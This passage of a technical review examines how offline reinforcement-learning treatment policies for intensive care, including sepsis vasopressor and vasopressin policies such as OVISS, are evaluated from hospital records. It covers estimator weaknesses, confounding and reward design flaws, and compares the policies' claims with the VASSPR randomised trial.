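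### When the estimators agree

Because these methods have different weaknesses, researchers often take agreement between them as reassurance. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a policy on data from 500 patients, with a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death. The policy scored 0.214 higher than doctors under doubly robust estimation, and it also scored higher under fitted Q-evaluation. If the whole gain came from survival, mortality would fall from 15% to below 5%, a larger drop than smaller ventilator breaths achieved in the ARMA trial. Pei and colleagues argue that the agreement is informative because doubly robust estimation suffers from erratic weights and fitted Q-evaluation from extrapolation.

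That argument is reasonable for those two errors, but two methods can also agree because they share an error. In the imaginary state with 120 patients, where the records did not show who was severely ill, all the estimators above would underestimate deaths under a policy of treating nobody, just as the learning program did. The term "doubly robust" refers to errors in fitting a model, not to information missing from the state.

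Differences in severity can bias an evaluation even when severity is recorded. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used fitted Q-evaluation to study the choice of clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, with a penalty for early deterioration. The learned policy scored 0.0101 higher than doctors (P = 0.0002), and a standard sensitivity check suggested that only a very strong unrecorded factor could account for the difference. But when Rhee subtracted the part of the reward that a model could predict from the patient's condition before treatment, the advantage fell to 0.0025 (P = 0.29).

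The estimator seems at least as much at fault as the reward, which Rhee blames for carrying information about severity. Subtracting an amount fixed before treatment lowers every policy's true value equally, so it should not change the gap between two policies. The gap probably shrank because fitted Q-evaluation had been attributing differences in how sick patients were to the policy. The new reward also dropped separate terms for death and near-complete recovery, which may explain part of the change.

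### Comparing patients by agreement

Many clinical papers add simpler comparisons that doctors find easier to read. One compares mortality between patients whose care matched the policy and patients whose care did not, as the VentPilot study did with ventilator-free days. Without further adjustment, this amounts to importance sampling with every weight set to one or zero, so it doesn't correct for which patients doctors tend to treat as the policy recommends. A policy of treating nobody would do very well on this test in the imaginary state, where untreated patients die half as often as treated ones.

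Another method is to plot mortality against the gap between the dose each patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The curve is often U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the gap is zero. The AI Clinician's developers used such a comparison as evidence for their policy. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for their learned policy, for one that chose doses at random, and for one that never gave treatment. All three curves had this shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

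This happens because doctors give most patients a low dose or none, and give a few very sick patients a high one. Suppose patients receive a vasopressor at 0, 0.1 or 1.0 µg/kg/min, and 10%, 20% and 50% of them die, respectively. Suppose also that a coin toss determines whether the recommended dose for each patient is 0 or 0.1. Everyone on the two lower doses is within 0.1 of the recommendation, and everyone on the highest dose is at least 0.9 away. The death rate is therefore lowest where the gap between the recommended and actual dose is small, even though the recommendations are random. Dividing doses into quartiles, as most sepsis studies do, produces much the same pattern, because doses in all but the top quartile are close to zero on the scale of the plot.

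### Evaluation inherits the reward

Every estimator above takes the reward as an input. With unlimited patients, perfect weights and no confounding, it would give the exact amount of reward a policy collects, whether or not that reward reflects what is good for the patient. Evaluators will therefore miss a wrong reward unless they also measure another outcome.

Of the two imaginary ventilation policies, Policy Y would score higher in a flawless evaluation that used ventilator-free days as the reward. Repeating the evaluation on the same records with death as the outcome would show that fewer patients die under Policy X. Le and colleagues designed fitted Q-evaluation for this kind of use, estimating a policy's performance on its main objective and on each safety constraint separately.

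A policy's return cannot be reliably converted into a mortality rate. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, made this conversion using the relationship between estimated values and observed deaths in patients treated by their doctors. That relationship may not hold under a new policy. If the reward includes laboratory results, a policy can raise its return by improving those alone, and its predicted mortality will fall even if no more patients survive. The same kind of conversion would have predicted that the drugs in CAST, which increased deaths, would reduce them.

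Elvira and colleagues note that the same set of weights can estimate one quantity well and another very badly, so rerunning the software on a second outcome may not give a reliable estimate. A per-decision estimate of the first lactate reward needs patients whose treatment matched the policy at the first decision, while an estimate of survival needs patients whose treatment matched it at every decision. Past records are therefore often least informative about deaths, the outcome most needed to expose a bad lactate reward.

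## Which reward failures did offline evaluation catch, and which did it miss?

Value estimates from past records exposed few of the faults described so far, and in two sepsis studies they were higher for the more dangerous of two policies. Estimated value fell when Jia and colleagues discouraged sudden jumps in vasopressor dose, and also when Festor and colleagues penalised the AI Clinician's dangerous decisions.

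Researchers mostly found faults by other means:

| Fault | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Sudden jumps in vasopressor dose | A count of recommended dose changes (Jia and colleagues) |
| Very low blood pressure left untreated | A chart of one patient (Jeter and colleagues), then a count of dangerous decisions (Festor and colleagues) |
| Minimal treatment for the sickest patients | A comparison of recommendations across SOFA scores (Gottesman and colleagues) |
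| Implausible recoveries in a simulator built from records | Doctors' notes on the real patients (Ji and colleagues) |
| Rare fatal failures in insulin dosing | Thousands of simulated days (Fox and colleagues) |
| A stroke policy's false advantage over doctors | A diagnostic that removed the predictable part of the reward (Rhee) |

Several of these faults came from the data or the algorithm, not the reward. Pure reward faults, such as the lactate cycle, are even harder to detect with an offline estimate, because the extra points raise the estimate.

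### Simple policies that beat doctors

An easy way to test an evaluation method is to apply it to an obviously bad policy. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Position*, using sepsis records from MIMIC-III. They ran 17,550 evaluations, covering ten policies, nine measures, 13 patient groups, three rewards and five random seeds. Four of the policies came from reinforcement learning, one copied doctors, and five were deliberately naive, such as choosing treatments at random, giving nobody any drugs or giving everybody the highest doses.

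One of the rewards used NEWS2, an early-warning score based on vital signs. At each step, the program lost the patient's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and it lost 1 more if the patient died. The doctors' actual average return was −4.39. The estimates for seven of the policies were as follows (closer to zero is better):

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
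| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Highest doses for everybody | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Random treatment | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Copying doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network (DQN) | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Both methods rated random treatment above the doctors. The doubly robust estimates ranked all ten policies above the doctors, and giving every patient the highest doses came second. The policy that copies doctors gives a rough idea of the size of the error. It matched their choices only moderately well, but its true return should be somewhere near −4.39, so its estimate of −0.36 is probably about four points too high.

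With a different reward, the reinforcement learning policies generally beat the naive ones, so a team that had tried only that reward would have had no warning. The top-ranked algorithm also changed with the reward. DQN ranked first most often with the NEWS2 reward, and CQL did with a survival reward. With Raghu and colleagues' SOFA and lactate reward, a policy that copied doctors ranked first more often than any of the four learned policies. These changes are less worrying than the success of random treatment, because policies trained for different goals should rank differently.

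When a naive policy is estimated to outperform doctors, Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the evaluation method is unreliable. It can also mean that the estimate is right and the reward is wrong. For example, if the reward is minus the SOFA score, a policy of never giving vasopressors may actually collect more reward than doctors do, because giving the drug itself raises the score.

The NEWS2 reward can score early death better than survival, as the Magni reward for insulin could. A patient who dies in the first four hours can't score below −2, which is much better than the doctors' average of −4.39. No estimate based on the same reward could reveal this fault.

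The team also tried recalibrating the predicted probabilities of doctors' choices, which should make importance sampling more accurate. But recalibration moved more of the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which made the largest weights even larger. Some naive policies still scored higher than the doctors, whichever reward the team used.

### Changing the reward on the same patients

Scoring every policy on deaths, regardless of the reward it was trained on, avoids part of this problem. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from recorded decisions. Their reward combined the main factors behind deaths with indicators from treatment guidelines. Estimated mortality ranged from 11.3% to 17.2% depending on the reward, compared with 14.5% for doctors.

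This is one of the few cases where an estimate could have revealed a bad reward, since a policy with an estimated mortality of 17.2% looks worse than current care. The 11.3% figure is less reliable, because the best of several estimates is usually good partly by chance, and confounding by severity can make a policy that favours light treatment look better than it is.

A policy can also change for reasons that have no medical meaning. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), Lu, Shahn and colleagues studied Duel-DDQN, the type of neural network that Raghu and colleagues had used for sepsis. They found that the learned policy could change significantly with the choice of patient measurements, network design, time step, reward and random seed. Sun and Tang highlight the effect of moving from four-hour to hourly steps.

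Comparing policies in this way needs no estimate of survival. If two versions that differ only in their random seed recommend different doses for the same patient, the training records are not enough to determine which dose is better. However, a stable policy can still be wrong. For example, a program that learned from the confounded state with 120 patients would recommend no treatment, whatever the seed.

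Rhee's stroke study tested five families of algorithms and 14 rewards, though not in every combination. One reward gave the learned policy an advantage over doctors of 0.0069 (P = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration, which seems clinically sensible, produced the larger, misleading advantage (P = 0.0002). Even with so many combinations tested, chance is a poor explanation for this advantage, because its P value would still be only 0.014 if multiplied by 70, the number of possible pairings of algorithm and reward. The result would therefore have passed a standard correction for multiple tests, and it took a check of patients' initial condition to expose it.

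### Treatments credited with the wrong changes

Most studies divide hospital records into windows of equal length, and the way they number the windows can reverse what a treatment seems to do. Suppose the woman with pneumonia has a low blood pressure all morning and doctors start norepinephrine at noon:

| Window | Average blood pressure (mmHg) | Vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 to 12:00 | 58 | none |
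| 12:00 to 16:00 | 72 | norepinephrine |
| 16:00 to 20:00 | 72 | norepinephrine |

The usual indexing pairs the measurements from one window with the treatment from the same window, and takes the next window as the result. It produces two steps:

1. Blood pressure is 58, doctors give no vasopressor, and blood pressure rises to 72.
2. Blood pressure is 72, doctors give norepinephrine, and blood pressure stays at 72.

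A program trained on these steps would learn that low blood pressure recovers by itself and that norepinephrine has no effect. Any reward for the improvement goes to the decision to withhold treatment. The policy also requires information that isn't available yet, because a doctor choosing a dose at noon can't know the average blood pressure from noon to four.

Tang and colleagues examine this misalignment in *Off by a beat* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). The remedy is to pair the measurements from one window with the treatment from the next. With this pairing, blood pressure in the example's first step starts at 58 and rises to 72 after doctors give norepinephrine. In the second step, doctors continue the drug and blood pressure stays at 72. Sun and Tang index their data this way.

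Testing on held-out patients doesn't reveal the error if their records are indexed the same way. The test set then contains the same false recoveries, so fitted Q-evaluation will learn that withholding the drug works. Importance sampling will credit a policy that withholds it, because untreated patients appear to get better in the records. The policy's estimated value could rise as the policy learns the error more thoroughly.

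The corrected indexing can fail in a different way. Suppose a patient's glucose averages 140 mg/dL during the morning. It reaches 260 at 12:30, a nurse increases the insulin ten minutes later, and the average from noon to four is 220. The corrected step records a starting glucose of 140, an increase in insulin and a final glucose of 220, so insulin appears to have raised glucose. A glucose reward then penalises the nurse's decision for a rise that came before it.

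Using the corrected indexing, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in most of the insulin adjustments that fell in the same window as the preceding reading. The share grew as the windows got longer. In the insulin example, the usual indexing would have been right, since it pairs the high glucose with the extra insulin. Which version is wrong depends on when doctors act within the window and how fast the treatment works, so only using the actual times can correct both. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies, 43 of which used records resampled to regular intervals.

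### Testing the estimates against a simulator

Hospital records can't show how wrong an estimate of a policy's performance is, because nobody knows how the policy would have performed. Frost and colleagues avoided this problem by using simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. They first trained a program by trial and error to stand in for a competent clinician, adjusting insulin at irregular intervals. They then trained three offline algorithms on its records, either unaltered or converted to regular time steps, and ran the resulting policies in the simulator to measure their true returns.

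Policies trained on four-hour windows did up to 60% worse than those trained on the unaltered records. Fitted Q-evaluation missed this when it used the same windows, and its estimates were far too high. Its estimates were reasonably accurate on the unaltered records, and fairly accurate when the researchers filled in a decision at every ten-minute step instead of averaging over windows. However, most policies trained on the filled-in records did no better than the simulated clinician.

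This is good evidence that fitted Q-evaluation can work and that averaging over long windows can ruin its estimates. The size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals. The simulated clinician made decisions at random times, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. The simulated clinician also acted only on the readings it received, so the test left out what doctors notice at the bedside and never record.

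### Shorter steps and fewer matching patients

Shorter time steps lose less information about timing, but they make importance sampling harder. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays, of which 5.9% ended in death. They trained policies at each step size and tested each policy on data at all four. The reward was +100 for survival and 0 for death, and they didn't discount it in the evaluation, so each estimate can be read as a survival percentage, which was 94.09 for the doctors.

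During model selection, the policies with the smallest effective sample sizes had estimated survival close to 100%, and the estimates fell as the effective sample size grew. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate would therefore have meant choosing the one supported by the least evidence. Sun and Tang set minimum effective sample sizes to prevent this, but had to pick the cut-offs by hand.

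The final tests also produced a high estimate from very little data. On the two-hour data, the highest weighted estimate was 96.88, for a policy trained on eight-hour steps. That would mean deaths fell by almost half, but the effective sample size was only 2.19 patients. During selection, the largest effective sample sizes were about 80 on hourly data, compared with more than 350 on eight-hour data. Shorter steps are more realistic, but they leave less usable evidence because each patient's doctors have more chances to depart from the policy.

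Fitted Q-evaluation gave misleadingly precise estimates. Its 95% intervals were much narrower, often less than half a point wide, but for the more stable of the two groups of policies, ten of the 16 published estimates lie outside their own intervals. When Sun and Tang tested the four policies in this group on four-hour data, the method gave all of them the same estimate, 95.30, so it could not be used to rank them.

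Sun and Tang conclude that policies trained on one-hour or two-hour steps were the most stable and performed best overall when a fixed model of the doctors' behaviour guided training. The ranking changed when a neural network learned that behaviour during training instead. They also found that the policies' treatment choices differed substantially from the doctors', which may limit the policies' use even where their estimated performance is high.

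### Checking whether the weighted patients are comparable

Importance sampling should make patients on different treatments comparable, and the standard statistical check for this is called covariate balance. In the imaginary state with 120 patients, 79% of treated patients and 3% of untreated patients are severely ill. If the records include severity, correct weights count each treated moderate patient eight times and each untreated severe patient 20 times, so that both groups become one-third severe. A large difference between the groups after weighting would show that the weights were wrong.

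Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied the check to the usual sepsis problem, with 25 actions and up to 18 four-hour steps. Earlier studies with continuous patient states had not modelled the doctors' choices, so the team trained its own model. For each measurement, such as heart rate, they then compared patients who had received different sequences of treatment:

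$$\text{imbalance} = \frac{|\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2|}{\sqrt{(\hat\sigma_1^2 + \hat\sigma_2^2)/n}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ are the weighted averages for the two sequences, $\hat\sigma_1^2$ and $\hat\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of the weighted values, and $n$ is the number of patients. The imbalance was above 0.25, the usual limit, so the groups failed the check.

That failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers set the 0.25 limit for a formula that divides by the standard deviation, and the formula used here divides by the much smaller standard error. Two groups drawn from the same population would exceed 0.25 by chance about 80% of the time. Spear and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may not strictly apply.

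In their second test, they checked whether weighting made the groups more alike. On the test records, weighting helped for only the first two steps. When the team considered only fluid doses, which reduced the number of actions to five, it helped for four. At later steps, some weights were so large that the variances exceeded the largest number the software could store.

Researchers often cap large weights, but capping made the balance look better only by removing the adjustment. Suppose doctors had a 50% chance of making each recorded decision and the cap is 1,000. After ten decisions, every patient's weight would be 1,024, so all the weights would be cut to 1,000 and every patient would count equally. The weighted comparison would then be the same as an unweighted one, which compares sicker patients with healthier ones. Dividing by the sum of the weights led to a similar result because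 so few patients shared each sequence of treatment.

Spear and colleagues conclude that either the sepsis studies are at high risk of bias or the existing checks can't assess treatments this long. The second explanation has more support, because the check stops working after a few steps. Even so, the studies still lack evidence that their comparisons are fair. Passing the check would not have been enough to show this either, because balance in the recorded measurements can't rule out unrecorded differences.

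### Changing a patient's lactate to see what the policy does

A counterfactual audit tests how changing one measurement in a patient's record affects the recommended treatment. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) used such audits to compare two sepsis systems, MedDT and HCT-RL. MedDT predicts the doctors' next dose from the patient's measurements, previous doses and a target return. HCT-RL doesn't take previous doses as input, and it learns from estimated returns as well as the doctors' choices.

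MedDT did better than HCT-RL on the standard tests. Its doses were much closer to the doctors' (a mean squared error of 0.0098 versus 0.0742), and fitted Q-evaluation gave it a higher value (65.29 versus 63.43). Ren and Liao then set lactate to each of 15 levels, keeping the rest of each record the same. As lactate rose from its lowest level, HCT-RL steadily increased treatment, by about 10% in all. MedDT cut treatment by about 15% at moderate to high levels, then partly reversed the cut at the most extreme levels.

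Ren and Liao attribute this to end-of-life care. When doctors stop trying to prolong a dying patient's life, they withdraw vasopressors while lactate is very high, and a program that copies them may learn to do the same for patients who could recover. The explanation is plausible, but the records didn't label which patients were receiving comfort care, so the study couldn't test it directly. The lactate results also come from one of five training runs. They measure fluid and vasopressor together, although the abstract describes a fall in vasopressor dose.

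A second audit lowered blood pressure in the input data, first alone and then together with a faster heart rate and higher lactate to represent a sicker patient. HCT-RL increased vasopressors more sharply for the sicker patient, while MedDT responded almost identically in both cases. On the newer MIMIC-IV records from the same hospital, MedDT recommended less vasopressor for the sicker patient. Both audits found dangerous-looking behaviour that the standard tests had missed.

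MedDT was trained to match doctors' doses, so its fault is not mainly a reward failure. The lactate audit would also be a poor way to catch the reward failures in sepsis. It assumes that higher lactate always calls for more treatment, but lactate can rise because of liver disease or epinephrine, and ANDROMEDA-SHOCK did not support using it as a treatment target. A policy that overtreats high lactate because it is rewarded for every fall in lactate would easily pass the audit.

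Ren and Liao describe the audits as a necessary safety screen that can't show whether patients would do better. Interpreting their results also takes some judgement. Setting lactate very high while leaving every other measurement unchanged creates a combination that real patients may never have, so an odd recommendation for it may never matter in practice.

### Rejecting bad policies and approving good ones

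The strongest argument for offline evaluation is that it can reject poor policies before anyone tries them. In *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models*, a policy that chose sepsis treatments at random had an average reward of −8.27, well below the doctors and every learned policy. Random treatment should score worst, as it did here, whereas Luo and colleagues found the opposite with the NEWS2 reward. The result is only partly reassuring, because the reward was the negative of the SOFA score. Random treatment gives many patients vasopressors they don't need, which raises their SOFA score and so lowers the reward, even if the drugs do no harm.

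Rejecting a very bad policy also requires far fewer patients than approving a slightly better one. Sun and Tang's more stable policies had an effective sample size of about 48 on hourly data. With a sample of that size, a policy with an estimated survival rate of 75% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If the doctors' survival rate were 94%, the policy would be three standard errors below it, and a team could reasonably reject the policy. Distinguishing a survival rate of 95% from 94% with the usual 95% confidence would require an effective sample size of about 1,900. Both calculations assume that the weights are right and that the records contain enough examples of the treatments the policy recommends.

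Practice has improved in other ways. Pei and colleagues included random treatment as a comparison, trained their evaluation models separately from the model that selected treatments, and finalized the evaluation models before applying them to the test patients. Training the models separately reduces the risk that a policy will score well by exploiting errors in its own evaluator, but it does not remove errors from the patient records they share.

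*Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, a 2026 master's thesis from UCLA, compared a policy that imitated doctors with two reinforcement learning policies. All three sensibly gave more vasopressor at lower blood pressures. The policies' confidence intervals from weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation overlapped, so the evaluation gave no firm reason to prefer reinforcement learning to imitation.

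Offline evaluation can therefore justify dropping a policy that has clearly higher estimated mortality or makes plainly dangerous recommendations. It can also show that the records contain too little evidence to judge a policy. It can't establish that a policy will save more lives than doctors do, because that depends on assumptions about unrecorded severity and timing that the records can't confirm. A modest fall in estimated value, like those Jia's and Festor's teams saw, is not a good reason to go back to the more dangerous policy.

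## What happened when the recommendations were tested on patients?

Few reinforcement learning policies trained on hospital records have been tested on patients. The closest thing to a direct check concerns vasopressin. In March 2025, one team published a learned policy for starting the drug, and in October 2026 another reported a large randomised trial of when to start it.

Vasopressin is a hormone that narrows blood vessels through a different mechanism from norepinephrine, and people in septic shock tend to run short of it. Adding it usually lets doctors reduce the norepinephrine dose. International guidelines recommend vasopressin when norepinephrine alone is not enough, but don't specify the norepinephrine dose at which to start it. Murray and colleagues note that some doctors start it once norepinephrine reaches 0.25 to 0.5 µg/kg/min. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin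 initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* attributes the guidelines' vague wording to a lack of randomised trials.

VASST, an older trial, found no overall survival benefit from vasopressin, but it gave some reason to think that starting the drug earlier was better. Among patients with less severe shock, 26.5% of those given vasopressin died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of those not given it, according to *The Eight Unanswered and Answered Questions about the Use of Vasopressors*. However, the apparent difference in vasopressin's effect between milder and more severe shock could have been chance (P = 0.10).

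### The OVISS reward

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained the OVISS policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, all already receiving norepinephrine. Each hour, the policy chose whether to start vasopressin, but not what dose to give or when to stop. Each record ended after 120 hours, or earlier if the patient had been off norepinephrine for 12 hours, left intensive care or died.

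The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study by intensive care doctors, lists the rewards:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death, counted in the last hour of the record | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lower SOFA score over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lower lactate over the next six hours | +1 |
| Mean blood pressure rises from below 65 to at least 65 mmHg over the next four hours | +1 |
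| Lower norepinephrine dose over the next four hours | +1 |

The reward gives a point for each hour survived, but recovery ends the record, so patients who recover sooner collect fewer of these points. The Bottom Line notes that a patient who leaves for a ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies in intensive care after 44. A patient who dies later than that can score much higher than one who recovers. At the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a patient who recovers and whose record ends at hour 36 collects about 30 points from the survival and death terms, while one who stays in shock and dies at hour 100 collects about 56. The recovering patient would also earn up to six points an hour for improving, but a dying patient can earn those too during any temporary improvement.

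The SOFA term can also reward the same improvement several times. Suppose the score of the woman with pneumonia falls from 8 to 7 at hour 10 and stays there. For each of the six decisions from hour 4 to hour 9, the score six hours later is lower, so each decision earns 3 points. The one-point drop therefore earns 18 points before discounting and counts for nearly as much as a death. The Bottom Line criticises this kind of double counting, since a learning program already takes future rewards into account.

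Vasopressin can also add these points without helping any organ, because the SOFA score depends on the norepinephrine dose but not on vasopressin. If the woman starts vasopressin at hour 9 and her norepinephrine then drops from 0.15 to 0.08, her SOFA score falls by a point. That would add 18 points for SOFA and 4 for the lower norepinephrine dose, more than the penalty for a death. Most of those points are credited to the hours before she received vasopressin, so the program also rewards waiting. The formula therefore favours giving vasopressin at some stage over never giving it, but its effect on timing is hard to predict.

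The reward includes no penalty for starting vasopressin, although the drug has side effects and is expensive. The missing penalty may partly explain why the policy recommends vasopressin so readily, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of any one reward term.

### What the records seemed to show

Kalimouttou's team tested the policy on 628 other patients from the California hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In the second group, the policy and the doctors compared as follows:

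| | Doctors | OVISS policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since shock began (hours) | 5 | 4 |
| Median SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Under OVISS, nearly three times as many patients would get the drug. That is a bigger change than the timing, although people usually describe OVISS as advice to start earlier. The difference in timing is only an hour, and in the Boston records the policy started later than doctors did (5 hours against 4).

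The policy's average reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). On the held-out California patients, the interval ran from −48 to 129, so the policy had no clear lead in the hospitals where it was trained. When the researchers estimated each part of the reward separately, the policy led by 29 points on the mortality part. The penalty for a death is 20 points, so preventing every death could not by itself produce a 29-point lead. Either the researchers rescaled the components or the points for hours survived account for some of the lead.

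The result that attracted the most attention was based directly on deaths. Kalimouttou and colleagues checked whether the doctors' decision matched the policy's for each hour, then compared outcomes using a weighted regression. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91) and less than half the odds of needing dialysis or a similar treatment (odds ratio 0.47).

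Because this analysis counted real deaths, a bad reward alone cannot have produced the association. But the association did depend on the reward. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave every reward component the same weight, or when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps. A discount factor of 0.95 weakened it to 0.91, with an interval that included no effect. If the policy had found the right moment for each patient, one would hope the association would hold with two-hour steps too.

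Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the policy recommended it, only 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour.

### How much hidden confounding would it take?

Kalimouttou's team measured the strength of their result with an E-value, which is how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole association. For a risk ratio $R$ above 1, it is

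$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}$$

Inverting the odds ratio of 0.81 to put it above 1 gives 1.23. Because death was common in these patients, the usual approximation takes the square root of this, which gives $R$ = 1.11 and an E-value of 1.46, the figure the study reports. The same calculation for the weaker end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives only 1.27. A hidden factor of that strength would be enough to make the result statistically compatible with no effect.

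In septic shock, unmeasured factors could plausibly explain a difference in survival. The records used by the policy did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors drained or removed it, both of which can determine whether a patient lives. Kalimouttou's team acknowledged these omissions. They also suggested that patients who get vasopressin early may have more vigilant doctors, which would also help them survive.

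Two further checks were meant to expose confounding. The first found that agreement with the policy did not predict whether a patient died in an odd-numbered or even-numbered hour. But sicker patients die more often in both, so this check would find no association even if severity had badly distorted the main result. The second used a rule that started vasopressin for everyone two hours after shock began. Patients whose treatment followed the rule had slightly higher odds of death (odds ratio 1.10), a difference that chance could explain. The researchers intended the rule as a treatment that should have no effect, but it is also a simple version of "start early", and it showed no benefit in the same records.

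Murray and colleagues compared OVISS with earlier trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, whose pooled relative risk of death was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). They thought the larger benefit in OVISS called for caution, but considered it plausible that better timing could help.

A small study illustrates how agreement with a rule can mislead. De Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min and withhold it below that. When doctors followed the protocol, 30.6% of patients died, and when they didn't, 52.6% died. Agreement with a rule that withholds vasopressin at lower doses was therefore also associated with higher survival, and the difference was larger than for agreement with OVISS.

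The reason probably lies in which patients counted as treated according to protocol. By the published counts, 63 of these 98 patients never received vasopressin, which means their norepinephrine dose stayed below 0.25. They were the milder cases, and their doctors didn't have to do anything to follow the protocol. Of the 57 patients treated against protocol, 38 had reached 0.25 but didn't get vasopressin. The comparison is therefore largely between patients in mild shock and those in severe shock. After adjustment for severity, the odds ratio for departing from the protocol was still 2.27, but de Nadal doesn't treat this association as causal.

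### The VASSPR trial

The Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial (VASSPR) compared two fixed thresholds for adding vasopressin. Doctors were to add it when the total dose of other vasopressors, converted to norepinephrine equivalents, reached either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min. Everyone who got vasopressin received 0.03 units a minute. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) described the design in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* before the trial finished enrolling.

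The trial ran in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho and randomised hospitals instead of individual patients. A computer chose the threshold each hospital used in its first month, and the hospital then switched every month (a cluster-crossover design). Since each hospital used both thresholds many times, differences between hospitals or seasons should largely cancel out.

If the 70 kg woman with pneumonia had arrived in a low-threshold month, her nurse would have added vasopressin when her norepinephrine reached 7 µg a minute. In the next month, the nurse would have waited until it reached 28. If her dose peaked at 15, she would have received vasopressin only in the low-threshold month.

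The results appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports that the trial included 3,959 adults treated between February 2024 and July 2025, and that outcomes over 28 days did not differ significantly, with similar survival, time out of hospital and other measures of recovery. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) likewise reports no improvement in mortality or other outcomes. The most important of these was days alive without dialysis or similar kidney support, so the trial did not reproduce the kidney benefit seen in OVISS.

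Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the early threshold, a possible sign of harm. This fits how the drug works, because narrower vessels make it harder for a weakened heart to pump, but Europa Press reports that the difference had no meaningful effect on patients' outcomes. De Nadal also found more heart rhythm disturbance when doctors started the drug early than when they withheld it at high norepinephrine doses, but the comparison was small (9 of 19 patients against 5 of 38). The OVISS reward would reflect either complication only if it affected blood pressure, lactate, organ scores, norepinephrine or survival.

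Ithan Peltan, who led VASSPR, concluded that it is safe to wait and see whether a patient gets worse before giving an expensive infusion that may not be needed. When two strategies give the same survival, the one that treats fewer people is better. Peltan's reasoning takes this into account, but the OVISS reward could not, because it had no penalty for starting the drug.

### What the trial says about OVISS

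VASSPR did not test the OVISS policy, which had no single threshold. Among the patients the policy would have treated, the middle half would have started vasopressin at norepinephrine doses between 0.08 and 0.45 µg/kg/min. A quarter would therefore have started below VASSPR's early threshold and a quarter above its late one. The policy also took SOFA, lactate and the time since shock began into account. A defender of OVISS can say that the trial shifted the starting point equally for everyone, although the policy's purpose was to tailor it to each patient.

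The trial does count against the simpler claim, which many readers took from OVISS, that starting vasopressin earlier and in more patients saves lives. The two VASSPR thresholds were further apart than the median doses in OVISS (0.37 for doctors and 0.20 for the policy), so if earlier treatment in general had caused the lower mortality, the trial had a good chance of detecting that effect.

With hourly steps, the odds ratio of 0.81 is close to a 19% cut in the risk of dying at any given moment. If that cut held for 28 days in patients with a 33% mortality, the rate VASSPR's planners assumed, mortality would fall to $1 - 0.67^{0.81}$, or about 28%. Peltan and colleagues had planned for 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 33.0% to 27.6%. The trial enrolled nearly twice as many, so it's unlikely to have missed an effect that large by chance, although it could easily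 have missed a benefit of one or two percentage points.

Poor adherence is a more serious worry. Doctors could ignore the threshold, and the analysis counted every patient in the group the hospital had been assigned that month. If the early threshold cuts deaths by 5.4 points but 30% of patients in each group get the other group's treatment, the difference between the groups shrinks to 2.2 points, which the trial would probably not detect. Patients whose norepinephrine never reached 0.1 reduce the difference further, because their treatment is the same under both thresholds. The planners expected about 30% of patients to stay below that dose.

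However, the hospitals made it easy to follow the thresholds. The electronic order for norepinephrine came with a vasopressin order that already contained the month's threshold, nurses could start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached it, and doctors who left out the vasopressin order saw a pop-up reminder. A difference in cardiogenic shock would also be surprising if doctors had mostly ignored the thresholds, though a small difference could be chance. Even if doctors only partly followed the thresholds, the result is still relevant to a learned policy, because they would be just as free to ignore a computer's advice.

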